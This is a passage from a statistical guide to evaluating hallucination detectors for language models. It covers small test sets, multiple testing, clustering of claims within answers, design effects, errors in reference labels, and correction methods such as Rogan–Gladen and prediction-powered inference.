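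Either way, the size of the lead remains very uncertain. For paired differences, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, while Arawjo prefers a formula by Bonett and Price, which had better worst-case coverage in his simulations. On these ten claims, Bonett and Price's formula gives an interval of 5 to 78 percentage points for the first detector's lead.

A larger test set may still contain few informative questions. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses Arabic test sets of 150 to 198 questions to compare models before and after fine-tuning. In most comparisons, fewer than 20 answers changed in either direction, and in several, fewer than ten. In those cases, the researchers trusted an exact test over their bootstrap intervals. Most of the study's intervals included zero, so fine-tuning may have made no difference in those comparisons.

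### Luck and multiple tries

A useless detector could also produce results this good by luck. If a detector assigns scores at random, without ties, all 252 arrangements of the five fabricated and five supported claims are equally likely. Only one puts all the fabricated claims on top, so the chance of perfect separation is 1 in 252, or 0.4%. Seven arrangements give an AUROC of 0.88 or more, so the chance of doing at least as well as the example is 7 in 252, or 2.8%.

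So the ten claims do provide some evidence that the detector is better than guessing. But this assumes that the evaluator tried one detector once. If someone tries 20 useless detectors whose scores are independent of one another, the chance that at least one separates the claims perfectly is:

1 − (251/252)²⁰ ≈ 8%

If 20 independent detectors score the ten claims at random, the chance that at least one reaches an AUROC of 0.88 is 43%. Real detectors often rely on similar signals, so 20 of them would amount to fewer than 20 independent tries. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tries, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0025 for 20 tries. A detector scoring at random has a 1 in 252 chance, or about 0.004, of separating the ten claims perfectly. Even a perfect score would therefore miss the corrected threshold, so ten claims are too few for a search across 20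 detectors.

An evaluator can easily make several tries without noticing, by rewording the detector's instructions, dropping a probe that seems unfair, or choosing the threshold after seeing the scores. A useless detector that flags exactly five of the ten claims gets at least eight verdicts right about 10% of the time. This rises to 18% if the evaluator can pick the best threshold afterwards.

Nicholls warns that anyone who searches among many methods will find some that look significantly better by chance. The problem also affects large benchmarks. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public comparison of nine language models on MMLU, which has more than 10,000 questions. After correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

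Significant results from small tests also exaggerate how well a detector works. With five claims of each kind, a detector must score an AUROC of at least 0.84 to beat chance at the 5% level. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 can reach that only by luck, and it will then look much better than it is. If people publish or act on only the significant results, nearly all the detectors they hear about from such tests will seem excellent.

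### What a few probes can establish

One confirmed example is enough to prove that something happens. The three wrong dissertation titles that Kalai and colleagues collected show that chatbots make up titles, but they are very weak evidence about how often. Even a random sample of ten answers with one fabrication is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

For the same reason, a single counterexample refutes an assertion that something never happens. If a company advertises that its detector never flags a true claim at a threshold of 0.5, the supported claim that scored 0.65 disproves this, provided it really is supported. An assertion that the false-alarm rate is below 1% is harder to refute. One false alarm among five true claims is suspicious but not conclusive, because a detector with a rate of exactly 1% would produce at least one about 5% of the time.

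A few probes can also reveal a broken pipeline. Someone may have reversed the scores so that a high number means low risk. The claim extractor may return nothing, or the search tool may fail and leave every claim "unverifiable". Faults like these affect almost every claim, so ten claims can reveal them nearly as well as a thousand. The best probes for this purpose have obvious answers. If a detector gives "Paris is the capital of France" a higher risk than a citation the evaluator has just invented, there is no point in running a large benchmark until someone has found out why.

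Probes can also target a suspected weakness. For example, HalluHard's checker might accept claims with invented web addresses because it treats the addresses as missing pages. An evaluator could test this with a few such claims. If the checker accepts them all, the weakness is real, but its importance depends on how often models invent addresses.

Rarer faults are easy to miss. The chance that *n* random probes all miss a fault that affects a share *r* of claims is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the same formula as for zero failures. For ten probes, it gives:

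| Share of claims affected | Chance that ten probes miss the fault |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 1% | 90% |

A clean result on ten probes is good evidence against a fault that affects half of all claims, but almost no evidence against one that affects 1% of them.

Small samples can also reveal very large effects. If a chatbot fabricates an answer to nine of ten randomly chosen questions about obscure cartographers, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 98%. The exact rate is unclear, but the evaluator can be fairly sure that the chatbot fabricates more often than not on such questions. If one detector judges all ten claims correctly and another gets all ten wrong, the exact paired test gives a *p* of 0.002. Ten questions are enough only when the difference is very large, and the evaluator should have chosen the comparison before seeing the results.

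### Small test sets chosen with care

The strongest case for small test sets depends on choosing the questions deliberately instead of at random. If some questions are highly informative and others are redundant, an evaluator could keep the informative ones and lose little. The best-known method of this kind is tinyBenchmarks, which Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses many earlier models' results to cluster similar questions, then keeps the question closest to the centre of each cluster. The evaluator can then estimate a new model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from its results on the selected questions.

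Knowing how other models did on each question can make a small test more informative. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of two models that each score 50% on a two-question test by getting different questions right. If 90% of other models answer the first question correctly and only 20% answer the second correctly, the model that got the second one right is probably better.

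Xiao and colleagues asked six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, each of 50 curated questions ten times. They used a new model's answers to calculate the probability that it belonged in each of seven places: below all six, above all six, or in one of the gaps between them. With 20 questions, the most likely place for each new model had a probability of at least 65%. With ten or fewer, the highest probability fell below 50%. Twenty questions were enough for a rough ranking, but at 65% there is still about a one in three chance that the model belongs somewhere else.

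Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well small selections of a benchmark's questions rank models. They measured the minimum detectable accuracy difference, which is the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which a selection ranks the better of two models first at least 80% of the time. A selection with a minimum detectable difference of 10 points can't reliably rank two models that are 5 points apart.

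The study used the published results of hundreds of models on four large benchmarks. In the main experiments, the selection methods were given data from 300 of those models. The table shows the detectable difference, in percentage points, for selections from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions. Anchor Points, another selection method, picks questions that represent others on which models behave similarly.

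| How the questions were chosen | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Careful question selection helps most when the set is very small. With ten questions from MMLU, the smallest detectable difference was 20 points for random selection and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. With ten questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it was 6 points for Anchor Points and almost 15 for most other methods. With around 250 questions, random selection was about as good as the other methods on the three largest benchmarks, and every method could detect differences of 2 points or less.

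Whether a few questions are enough depends on how similar the models are. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. About half of all pairs were at most 5 points apart. With 25 questions, no method could detect a difference smaller than 5 points, so none could reliably rank those pairs. Yauney and colleagues agree that ten well-chosen questions can give a general sense of a model's performance, and dispute only that such a set can separate models of similar quality.

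These methods are hard to apply to hallucination detectors because they choose questions using a long record of earlier results. Hundreds of language models have answered the questions in MMLU-Pro, while OpenHalDet covers only 16 detectors. Someone who writes ten new probes has no earlier results for them and can't know which are informative. Even with such a record, the selected claims could only predict how a detector would do on the full benchmark.

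## Why many claims can amount to few observations

The intervals for ten claims were calculated as if the claims were independent. Asking for longer answers is an easy way to collect more claims, but claims from the same answer usually aren't independent. Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot for a biography of Tilda Varnholm, splits it into 50 claims and finds that 30 are fabricated. The training data contained very little about Varnholm, so the chatbot guessed most of the details. A biography of Marie Curie might have contained only one fabrication in 50 claims. The evaluator has measured one biography well, but knows little about how often the chatbot fabricates details in biographies generally.

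Claims about one person tend to be similar in accuracy partly because the model learned either a lot or a little about that person. An early error could also lead to later ones. For example, a chatbot that puts Varnholm's birth in Luleå might then invent a school there. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on biographies by GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. An error slightly raised the chance that the next claim was also wrong, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had almost no relationship with whether claims further on were wrong. They also altered facts in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The share of supported claims in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the biography as a whole didn't get worse after that.

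That correlation of 0.1 leaves out differences between biographies, because Zhao and colleagues compared each claim with the average for its own biography. Those differences can be large. In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled names, dates and other short phrases in 157 biographies by ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to transfer existing true-or-false labels for atomic facts to the text, then corrected the results by hand. Overall, 15% of the phrases were hallucinated, but the rate was below 10% in 54 biographies and above 20% in 44. If every biography had the same underlying rate and its phrases were independent, chance would put only about eight biographies in each group.

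### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike claims from the same source are. A source is whatever the claims have in common, such as the biography or answer they come from.

ρ = variance between sources / (variance between sources + variance within sources)

If ρ is 0, two claims from one biography are no more alike than two from different biographies. If ρ is 1, all the claims in a biography have the same result, so checking one is as good as checking all of them. With *m* claims per source, a formula from survey research gives the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimated rate:

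design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of claims / design effect

The effective sample size is the number of independent claims that would give an equally precise estimate. HalluEntity has 18,785 entities, or about 120 per biography. If we assume for illustration that the correlation between entities in the same biography (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is about 12.9 and the effective sample size is about 1,460. Confidence intervals are about 3.6 times as wide as for the same number of independent entities, because their width grows with the square root of the design effect.

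| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18,785 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 8,590 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 2,710 |
| 0.1 | 12.9 | 1,460 |
| 0.3 | 36.6 | 513 |
| 1 | 119.6 | 157 |

Even a ρ of 0.01 reduces the effective sample size by more than half when each biography contributes 120 entities. With a ρ of 0.1, longer biographies would barely help, because the effective sample size for 157 biographies can never exceed 157/0.1 = 1,570, however many entities each one contains. Adding another 157 biographies of the same length would double the effective sample size. Longer biographies would also change what the evaluator is measuring. When Zhao and colleagues asked for about 500 words instead of 100, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5%, mainly because the model ran out of facts it had learned reliably.

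The relevant number of claims depends on the measure. Recall uses only hallucinated entities, of which HalluEntity has about 2,800, or 18 per biography. If ρ for the detector's successes and failures on these entities were also 0.1, the design effect would be 2.7 and the effective sample size about 1,050. The false-alarm rate uses the other 16,000 or so entities. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), these include neutral words such as "he" and "on", so a detector can get a low false-alarm rate partly by ignoring such words. Focus, the best of the study's five uncertainty scores, scores only keywords. Its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.57 for token entropy.

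Small differences on HalluEntity therefore need careful interpretation. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUROC of 79.7% for its best detector and 77.6% for GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt. Both results come from the same 157 biographies, so their standard errors are probably larger than the roughly half a percentage point that Hanley and McNeil's formula would give if all the entities were independent. The detector's two-point lead is probably less secure than that formula would suggest. Its lead is much clearer, at 18 points, on a measure that puts more weight on precision.

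### The value of ρ for hallucinated claims

The ρ of 0.1 is only an illustration. Published estimates of ρ for hallucinated claims seem to be rare or missing, so an evaluator has to estimate it from data with several labelled claims per source.

The HalluEntity results allow a rough estimate of ρ. Suppose the biographies with rates below 10% averaged 5%, those between 10% and 20% averaged 15%, and those above 20% averaged 27%, which roughly matches the overall rate. After subtracting the variation expected by chance, the variance between biographies is about 0.0064. The total variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a 15% rate is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so ρ is about 0.05. The three averages are guesses, and the calculation ignores differences within each group, so the true value may be somewhat higher.

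Even an exact value of ρ from HalluEntity would describe only how hallucinations cluster in ChatGPT's biographies. A detector's errors could cluster more strongly or less strongly than the hallucinations do. For example, a consistency check might catch nearly all the fabrications about one person, because the chatbot invents new ones each time, but miss nearly all those about another, because the chatbot repeats what it learned from a mistaken obituary. The value of ρ for recall would then be high even if every biography had the same number of fabrications.

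*Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a correlation (ρ) of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. But the study measured whether models name individual people, not whether their claims are true.

A large number of labels can come from only a few inputs. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) validates its automatic evaluators on 20 inputs, which produced 80 responses and 917 labels for whether evidence supports a claim. The paper argues that 80 responses are enough because the correlations stayed stable in samples of 30 to 80 responses. But those samples reuse the same 20 inputs, so they provide little evidence about what would happen with 20 new ones.

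### Repeated answers to the same probe

Asking each probe many times also produces a lot of data from few sources. An evaluator might do this because a chatbot can fabricate an answer on one attempt and decline on the next. With *k* probes and *R* answers to each, the variance of the average score has two parts:

variance = (variance between probes + variance within probes / *R*) / *k*

More answers shrink the part that comes from randomness within probes but leave the differences between probes untouched. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the questions range evenly from ones a model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the variance within them is 1/6. For ten probes of this kind, the formula gives:

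| Data | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 probes, 1 answer each | 15.8 points |
| 10 probes, 100 answers each | 9.2 points |
| 10 probes, unlimited answers | 9.1 points |
| 1,000 probes, 1 answer each | 1.6 points |

Collecting 100 answers to each of ten probes still tests only ten probes. In this example, the correlation between answers to the same probe (ρ) is 1/3 and the design effect is 34, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

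Repetition can help even less in practice. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Values of ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose results varied most between attempts. The models ran with little randomness, so repetition could help more at a more random setting.

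*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar pattern on MMLU, where differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

Repeated answers are more useful if the evaluator cares only about the questions in the test. A company might want to know how often its chatbot fabricates on ten questions that customers ask every day. Differences between those ten questions then add no sampling error, because the company isn't generalizing to other questions. When Zhou and colleagues treated all the runs as independent, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems. Two or three runs per problem were usually enough to estimate how much of the variance came from differences between problems and how much from differences between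 runs.

### Clustered standard errors

After an evaluation, clustered standard errors can account for the similarity between claims without a separate estimate of ρ. Social scientists developed the method, and Miller recommended it for language model evaluations. For each claim, the evaluator takes the result (1 if the detector was right, 0 if it was wrong) and subtracts the overall average. These deviations are added up within each source, and the totals are squared:

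clustered standard error = √(sum over sources of (total deviation)²) / number of claims

Errors in the same source add up to a large total, while correct results partly cancel errors that are spread across sources. Suppose the ten claims in the earlier example came from five answers, two from each. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector is right about eight of them, so the ordinary standard error is 12.6 percentage points. If both mistakes are in the same answer, the clustered standard error is 17.9 points.

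Accounting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. Miller computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the standard error was 1.34 percentage points with clustering and 0.44 without. On MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, it was 1.62 with clustering and 0.86 without. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only slightly larger with clustering.

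The method can fail badly when there are few sources. If the two mistakes in the example are in different answers, the clustered standard error is 11.0 points, smaller than the ordinary one. Five answers are too few to show whether the difference reflects a real pattern or luck. If all ten claims come from a single answer, the deviations add up to zero, so the standard error is also zero, even though the evaluator knows nothing about how other answers would differ.

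Another approach, the cluster bootstrap, resamples whole sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this for average factuality scores by resampling responses instead of individual claims, and *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) keeps three models' responses to each question together. But a cluster bootstrap also needs enough sources. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated a classifier that was right about 90% of the time on texts by different people, with a ρ of about 0.1. With fewer than 20 people and an average of 30 texts each, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time.

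Anglin got better results from a Wilson interval that uses the effective sample size, reduced further to account for the small number of sources. This further reduction multiplies that size by (1.96/*t*)², where *t* is the larger multiplier that statisticians use for small samples. For independent claims, 80 correct verdicts out of 100 gave an interval from 71% to 87%. If the 100 claims came from ten answers with a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size would be 53. Correcting for having only ten answers would lower it to about 40, and the interval would run from 65% to 90%.

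Comparing two detectors on the same biographies is often easier, because a difficult biography may lower both scores equally. The relevant ρ is then the ρ of the difference between the detectors on each claim, as in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). It could be close to zero even if each detector's errors cluster strongly, but it could also be high, for instance if one detector does better on biographies of obscure people and the other on those of famous people.

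### Predicting the loss from pilot data

An evaluation with few sources can't reliably measure how much its sources differ, but earlier data may provide that information. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether the design effect predicts the loss of precision. One part of the study used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. Problems from the same template share a structure but differ in their details. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on the problems and repeatedly drew sets of 100, using between ten and 100 templates.

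| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score | Intervals from resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

All four designs use 100 problems, and the ordinary intervals are about equally wide for each. With ten templates, the intervals contain the true score only about half the time.

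To predict the loss, Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from templates based on 15 original questions, then checked the prediction on templates based on other questions. Qiu predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.49 times as large with ten templates as with 100, and the measured ratio was 3.52. These figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions. Across all the designs, individual predictions ranged from 13% too low to 16% too high.

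The simple design effect gave a ratio of only 2.77 because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Each set of 100 templates used a large share of those available, so the sets overlapped a lot and their scores varied less, which the full prediction accounts for. But 2.77 was the right factor for correcting the ordinary intervals, because they also assume an unlimited supply. Widening the intervals by the factor for each design raised their coverage to between 93% and 98% in the three designs with fewer than 100 templates.

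Qiu also tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Tasks from the same repository were much less alike, with a median ρ of 0.034. Scores on 40 tasks from two repositories still had a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks chosen at random. Using the results of ten earlier AI systems, Qiu predicted that the ratio of these standard deviations would be 1.27 for new systems, and the measured median was 1.25. Intervals made by resampling whole repositories contained the true score only 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one.

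The correction also failed when Qiu counted a mathematics problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The widened intervals for ten templates then contained the true score only 76% of the time. An AUROC is also not a simple average over claims, so anyone using the correction for one would need to check separately that it works.

A good prediction doesn't prove that claims are alike because they share a source. In a third test, Qiu grouped mathematics problems by subject and difficulty, and the formula again predicted the extra variation fairly well. But that variation came from changes in the mix of problems, and it disappeared when every draw had the same mix. The same may be true of biographies. If some samples contain mostly obscure people and others mostly famous ones, part of the variation will come from the mix, and an evaluator can remove that part by fixing the share of each.

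The method carries over to hallucination detection, but these values of ρ don't, because they come from mathematics and coding data. Even between Qiu's two main benchmarks, ρ differed by a factor of about 20. To estimate ρ for a detector, an evaluator could label several claims from each of a few dozen answers and keep those answers out of the main evaluation. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources for a pilot, because smaller pilots gave much less reliable predictions. A new detector may still need its own estimate, since ρ can vary between systems even on the same tasks. On SWE-bench, where all the systems attempted the same tasks, it ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of systems.

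## Errors in the reference labels

The calculations so far assume that every reference label is correct. But these labels are verdicts from a person, a language model or a simple rule, and all three make mistakes. In the ten-claim example, suppose the evaluator can't find the source that confirms the supported claim with a score of 0.65, and labels it fabricated. The detector's AUROC rises from 0.88 to 0.96. If the evaluator instead mislabels the supported claim that scored 0.1, the AUROC falls to 0.71. A single wrong label can therefore make a detector look better or worse, depending on whether the detector also gave the mislabelled claim a high score.

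### Labels based on shared words

Many studies label answers by comparing their wording with a reference answer. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It divides the length of that series by the answer's length (precision) and by the reference's length (recall), then combines the two into an F1 score. An answer with an F1 below 0.3 typically counts as a hallucination.

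This rule penalises long answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replies with a 12-word sentence ending in "published in 1813". The reference answer is "1813", so one word in 12 matches, the F1 is 0.15, and the correct answer gets the label "hallucination". When the reference is a single word, any correct answer longer than five words fails. The rule can also pass wrong answers. Another model gives "23 episodes" as the length of a season of *Grey's Anatomy* when the reference is "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so the F1 is 0.5 and the answer passes.

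To measure how much this matters, the researchers labelled the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once by having GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer matched the reference in meaning. The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets: NQ-Open (3,610 real Google queries), TriviaQA (3,842 questions) and SQuAD (4,150 questions). On NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to GPT-4o-mini.

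The choice of labels also changed which detectors looked good. These are AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open. Eigenscore measures how much a model's hidden states vary across repeated answers, and eRank measures how varied those states are within one answer.

| Risk score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
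| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy is the worst of the five by one set of labels and the best by the other. The paper's headline result, a fall of up to 45.9%, is perplexity's drop from 0.852 to 0.584. The 45.9% comes from dividing the drop by the lower figure. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%.

With Llama, however, the average AUROCs of perplexity and semantic entropy were about 0.01 higher under the judge's labels. The gap between the two kinds of label tended to shrink when the prompt included five short example answers, probably because the models then wrote answers closer in form to the references. Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic measure didn't help much. When the prompt had no example answers, none of the four alternatives tested, including BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, matched the judge's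 labels as well as ROUGE-L did by AUROC.

### Answer length as a detector

Answer length comes first in the table under ROUGE-L labels because those labels largely measure length. The researchers also tested repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. Under ROUGE-L labels, four repetitions raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

Length remained useful under the judge's labels, because wrong answers really did tend to be longer. The researchers tested the length of a single answer, the average length of ten answers to the same question, and the variation in their length. With example answers in the prompt, the AUROCs averaged over the three question sets were:

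| Risk score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.713 |

For each model, one of the length scores beat Eigenscore, which requires access to hidden states. Eigenscore may partly measure length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. According to the paper, length can also rival or exceed semantic entropy. In these results, average length beat semantic entropy for one of the six combinations of model and question set and tied with it for another. Without example answers, semantic entropy did better in all six.

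A new detector with an AUROC of 0.70 on short questions may therefore only be detecting long answers. Reporting the AUROC of answer length alone on the same data would show how much the detector adds, and would take almost no work.

### Human labels and agreement

These comparisons depend on the judge's labels being better than ROUGE-L's. To check this, the researchers had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The judge and ROUGE-L both flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. But 73.6% of the judge's hallucination labels were right, compared with 40.1% of ROUGE-L's.

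The researchers selected cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't describe ordinary answers. The two can't have disagreed on all 200, since both caught nearly every wrong answer, but they disagreed much more often than they would in a random sample. The study shows that the judge is usually right when the two conflict, but not how often the judge is wrong overall.

Agreement between labellers also needs a correction for luck. Two people who each label 90% of claims as supported, without reading them, will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa removes this effect:

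kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The published figures fit a sample in which 70 of the 200 answers were wrong. In such a sample, the judge agreed with people on 86.5% of the answers, compared with about 51% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.72. ROUGE-L agreed with them on 48.5%, compared with 40% by chance, for a kappa of 0.14. The human labellers' kappa with one another was 0.80, so the judge agreed with people fairly close to as often as they agreed with one another, after correcting for chance.

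High agreement between labellers doesn't prove that their labels are true. If three people look up Tilda Varnholm and all find the obituary with the wrong birthplace, they will agree on a wrong label. Low agreement is more informative, because when two people give a claim opposite labels, at least one must be wrong or the labelling rules must be unclear.

### Refusals

A model that replies "I don't know" makes no factual claim about the question, so labellers need a rule for such replies. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations. OpenHalDet labels abstentions separately, and Li and colleagues excluded them from scoring.

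With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, and the judge marked only 18.3% of its answers as correct. The rest were labeled as hallucinations, although about 27% of them were refusals.

Counting refusals as hallucinations can raise or lower a detector's AUROC. Suppose the chatbot in the ten-claim example also refuses to answer five questions. If the evaluator leaves these refusals out, the AUROC is still 0.88. If the evaluator counts them as hallucinations, the AUROC falls to 0.44 when the detector gives each a risk score of 0.05, and rises to 0.94 when it gives each 0.95. A consistency check may well give refusals low scores, because a model that refuses every time is consistent. A length score may give them high scores, because a refusal is usually longer than a one-word answer.

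Refusals could partly explain why length performs well, since Llama refused more often when the prompt included examples, and average length also worked better with those prompts. But average length also improved for Mistral, which refused only about 3% of questions even with examples. When evaluating a detector of false claims, it is cleaner to leave refusals out of the AUROC and report their number separately.

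### Errors in search-based labels

A labeller with a search engine doesn't depend on matching words, but it makes other mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues audited the labels that Claude 4 Sonnet produced for their activation classifiers, a person independently checked 50 random entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With 50 entities, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 71% to 92%. The check covered only entities that Claude had picked out, so it couldn't measure how many errors Claude had overlooked.

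A second check addressed that gap by having a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as dialogue and then insert known errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. Claude found 729 of the 904 errors, or 80.6%. It never labelled an inserted error as supported, so it missed the other 175 because it had not picked them out for checking. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities.

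Both error rates could differ in real use. Obeso and colleagues point out that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what a model writes on its own, so Claude may make more mistakes on real responses. But the rephrasing may have introduced some errors by accident, in which case a few of the apparent false alarms were correct.

If these rates did hold for a new text, a low hallucination rate would look much higher than it is:

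apparent rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

For a true rate of 10%, this gives 0.10 × 0.806 + 0.90 × 0.158 = 0.223, or about 22%. Nearly two thirds of the flagged entities would be correct.

### Correcting a rate

Rogan and Gladen published a way to reverse this calculation in 1978, for medical screening tests:

true rate = (apparent rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

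Here the formula gives (0.223 − 0.158) / (0.806 − 0.158) = 0.10, which is the true rate. The labeller has to be better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

The correction works only if the labeller's error rates are the same on the new text. Suppose the new text covers more obscure topics and Claude wrongly flags 20% of the sound entities. The apparent rate is then 26%, and a correction based on the old false-alarm rate gives 16% instead of the true 10%. If Claude wrongly flags only 12%, the same correction gives about 5%.

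Researchers often have to assume that error rates measured on labelled examples also hold for other data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both comments came from people, and the paper says it is plausible but untested that the error rates apply to such pairs.

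If a labeller finds no defects, no formula can recover the true defect rate from its labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reported no defects in conversations with AI agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the apparent rate is zero, the corrected estimate is zero or negative, whatever the judge's recall. The judge's labels can't set an upper limit on the true rate unless people also check some of the conversations.

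Comparisons between models can go wrong even when each model's corrected rate looks reasonable. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well two judges separated right from wrong answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using Youden's J (recall minus the false-alarm rate, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The other had 0.53 and 0.18. In one comparison that applied the same judge error rates to both models, the correction ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

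In mathematics, the judges' performance differed much less between the two models. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before reusing error rates. Those measurements use up some of the labelling time that reuse was supposed to save.

### Combining automatic and human labels

Another approach, prediction-powered inference (PPI), does not need the labeller's recall or false-alarm rate. A person labels a random sample of the claims, and the evaluator subtracts the labeller's average error on that sample:

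estimate = automatic rate on all claims − (automatic rate on sample − human rate on sample)

Suppose an automatic labeller flags 22% of 10,000 entities as false. A person checks 200 of the 10,000 and finds that 12% are false, while the labeller flagged 25% of the same 200. The corrected estimate of the share of false entities is 22% − (25% − 12%) = 9%.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the automatic labels get:

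estimate = human rate on sample + λ × (automatic rate on all claims − automatic rate on sample)

A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the automatic labels. The evaluator picks the λ that should give the smallest variance. With the error rates from Claude's audit and a true rate of 10%, the best λ is about 0.34. The estimate in this example then becomes 12% + 0.34 × (22% − 25%) ≈ 11%.

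In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods and proved that, in large samples, PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction. They also showed that PPI++ with the best λ does as well as their more general method when labels have only two values. Their formulas show how useful a labeller is. The table gives the standard error of an estimated 10% hallucination rate with 200 randomly chosen human labels and an unlimited number of automatic ones, assuming independent entities.

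| Method | Labeller with 81% recall and 16% false alarms | Labeller with 95% recall and 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.0 points | 1.1 points |
| PPI | 2.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| PPI++ | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |

When the labeller makes errors as often as Claude did in the audit, even unlimited automatic labels barely help, and two of the three methods do worse than ignoring the automatic labels. With the better labeller, every method roughly halves the standard error.

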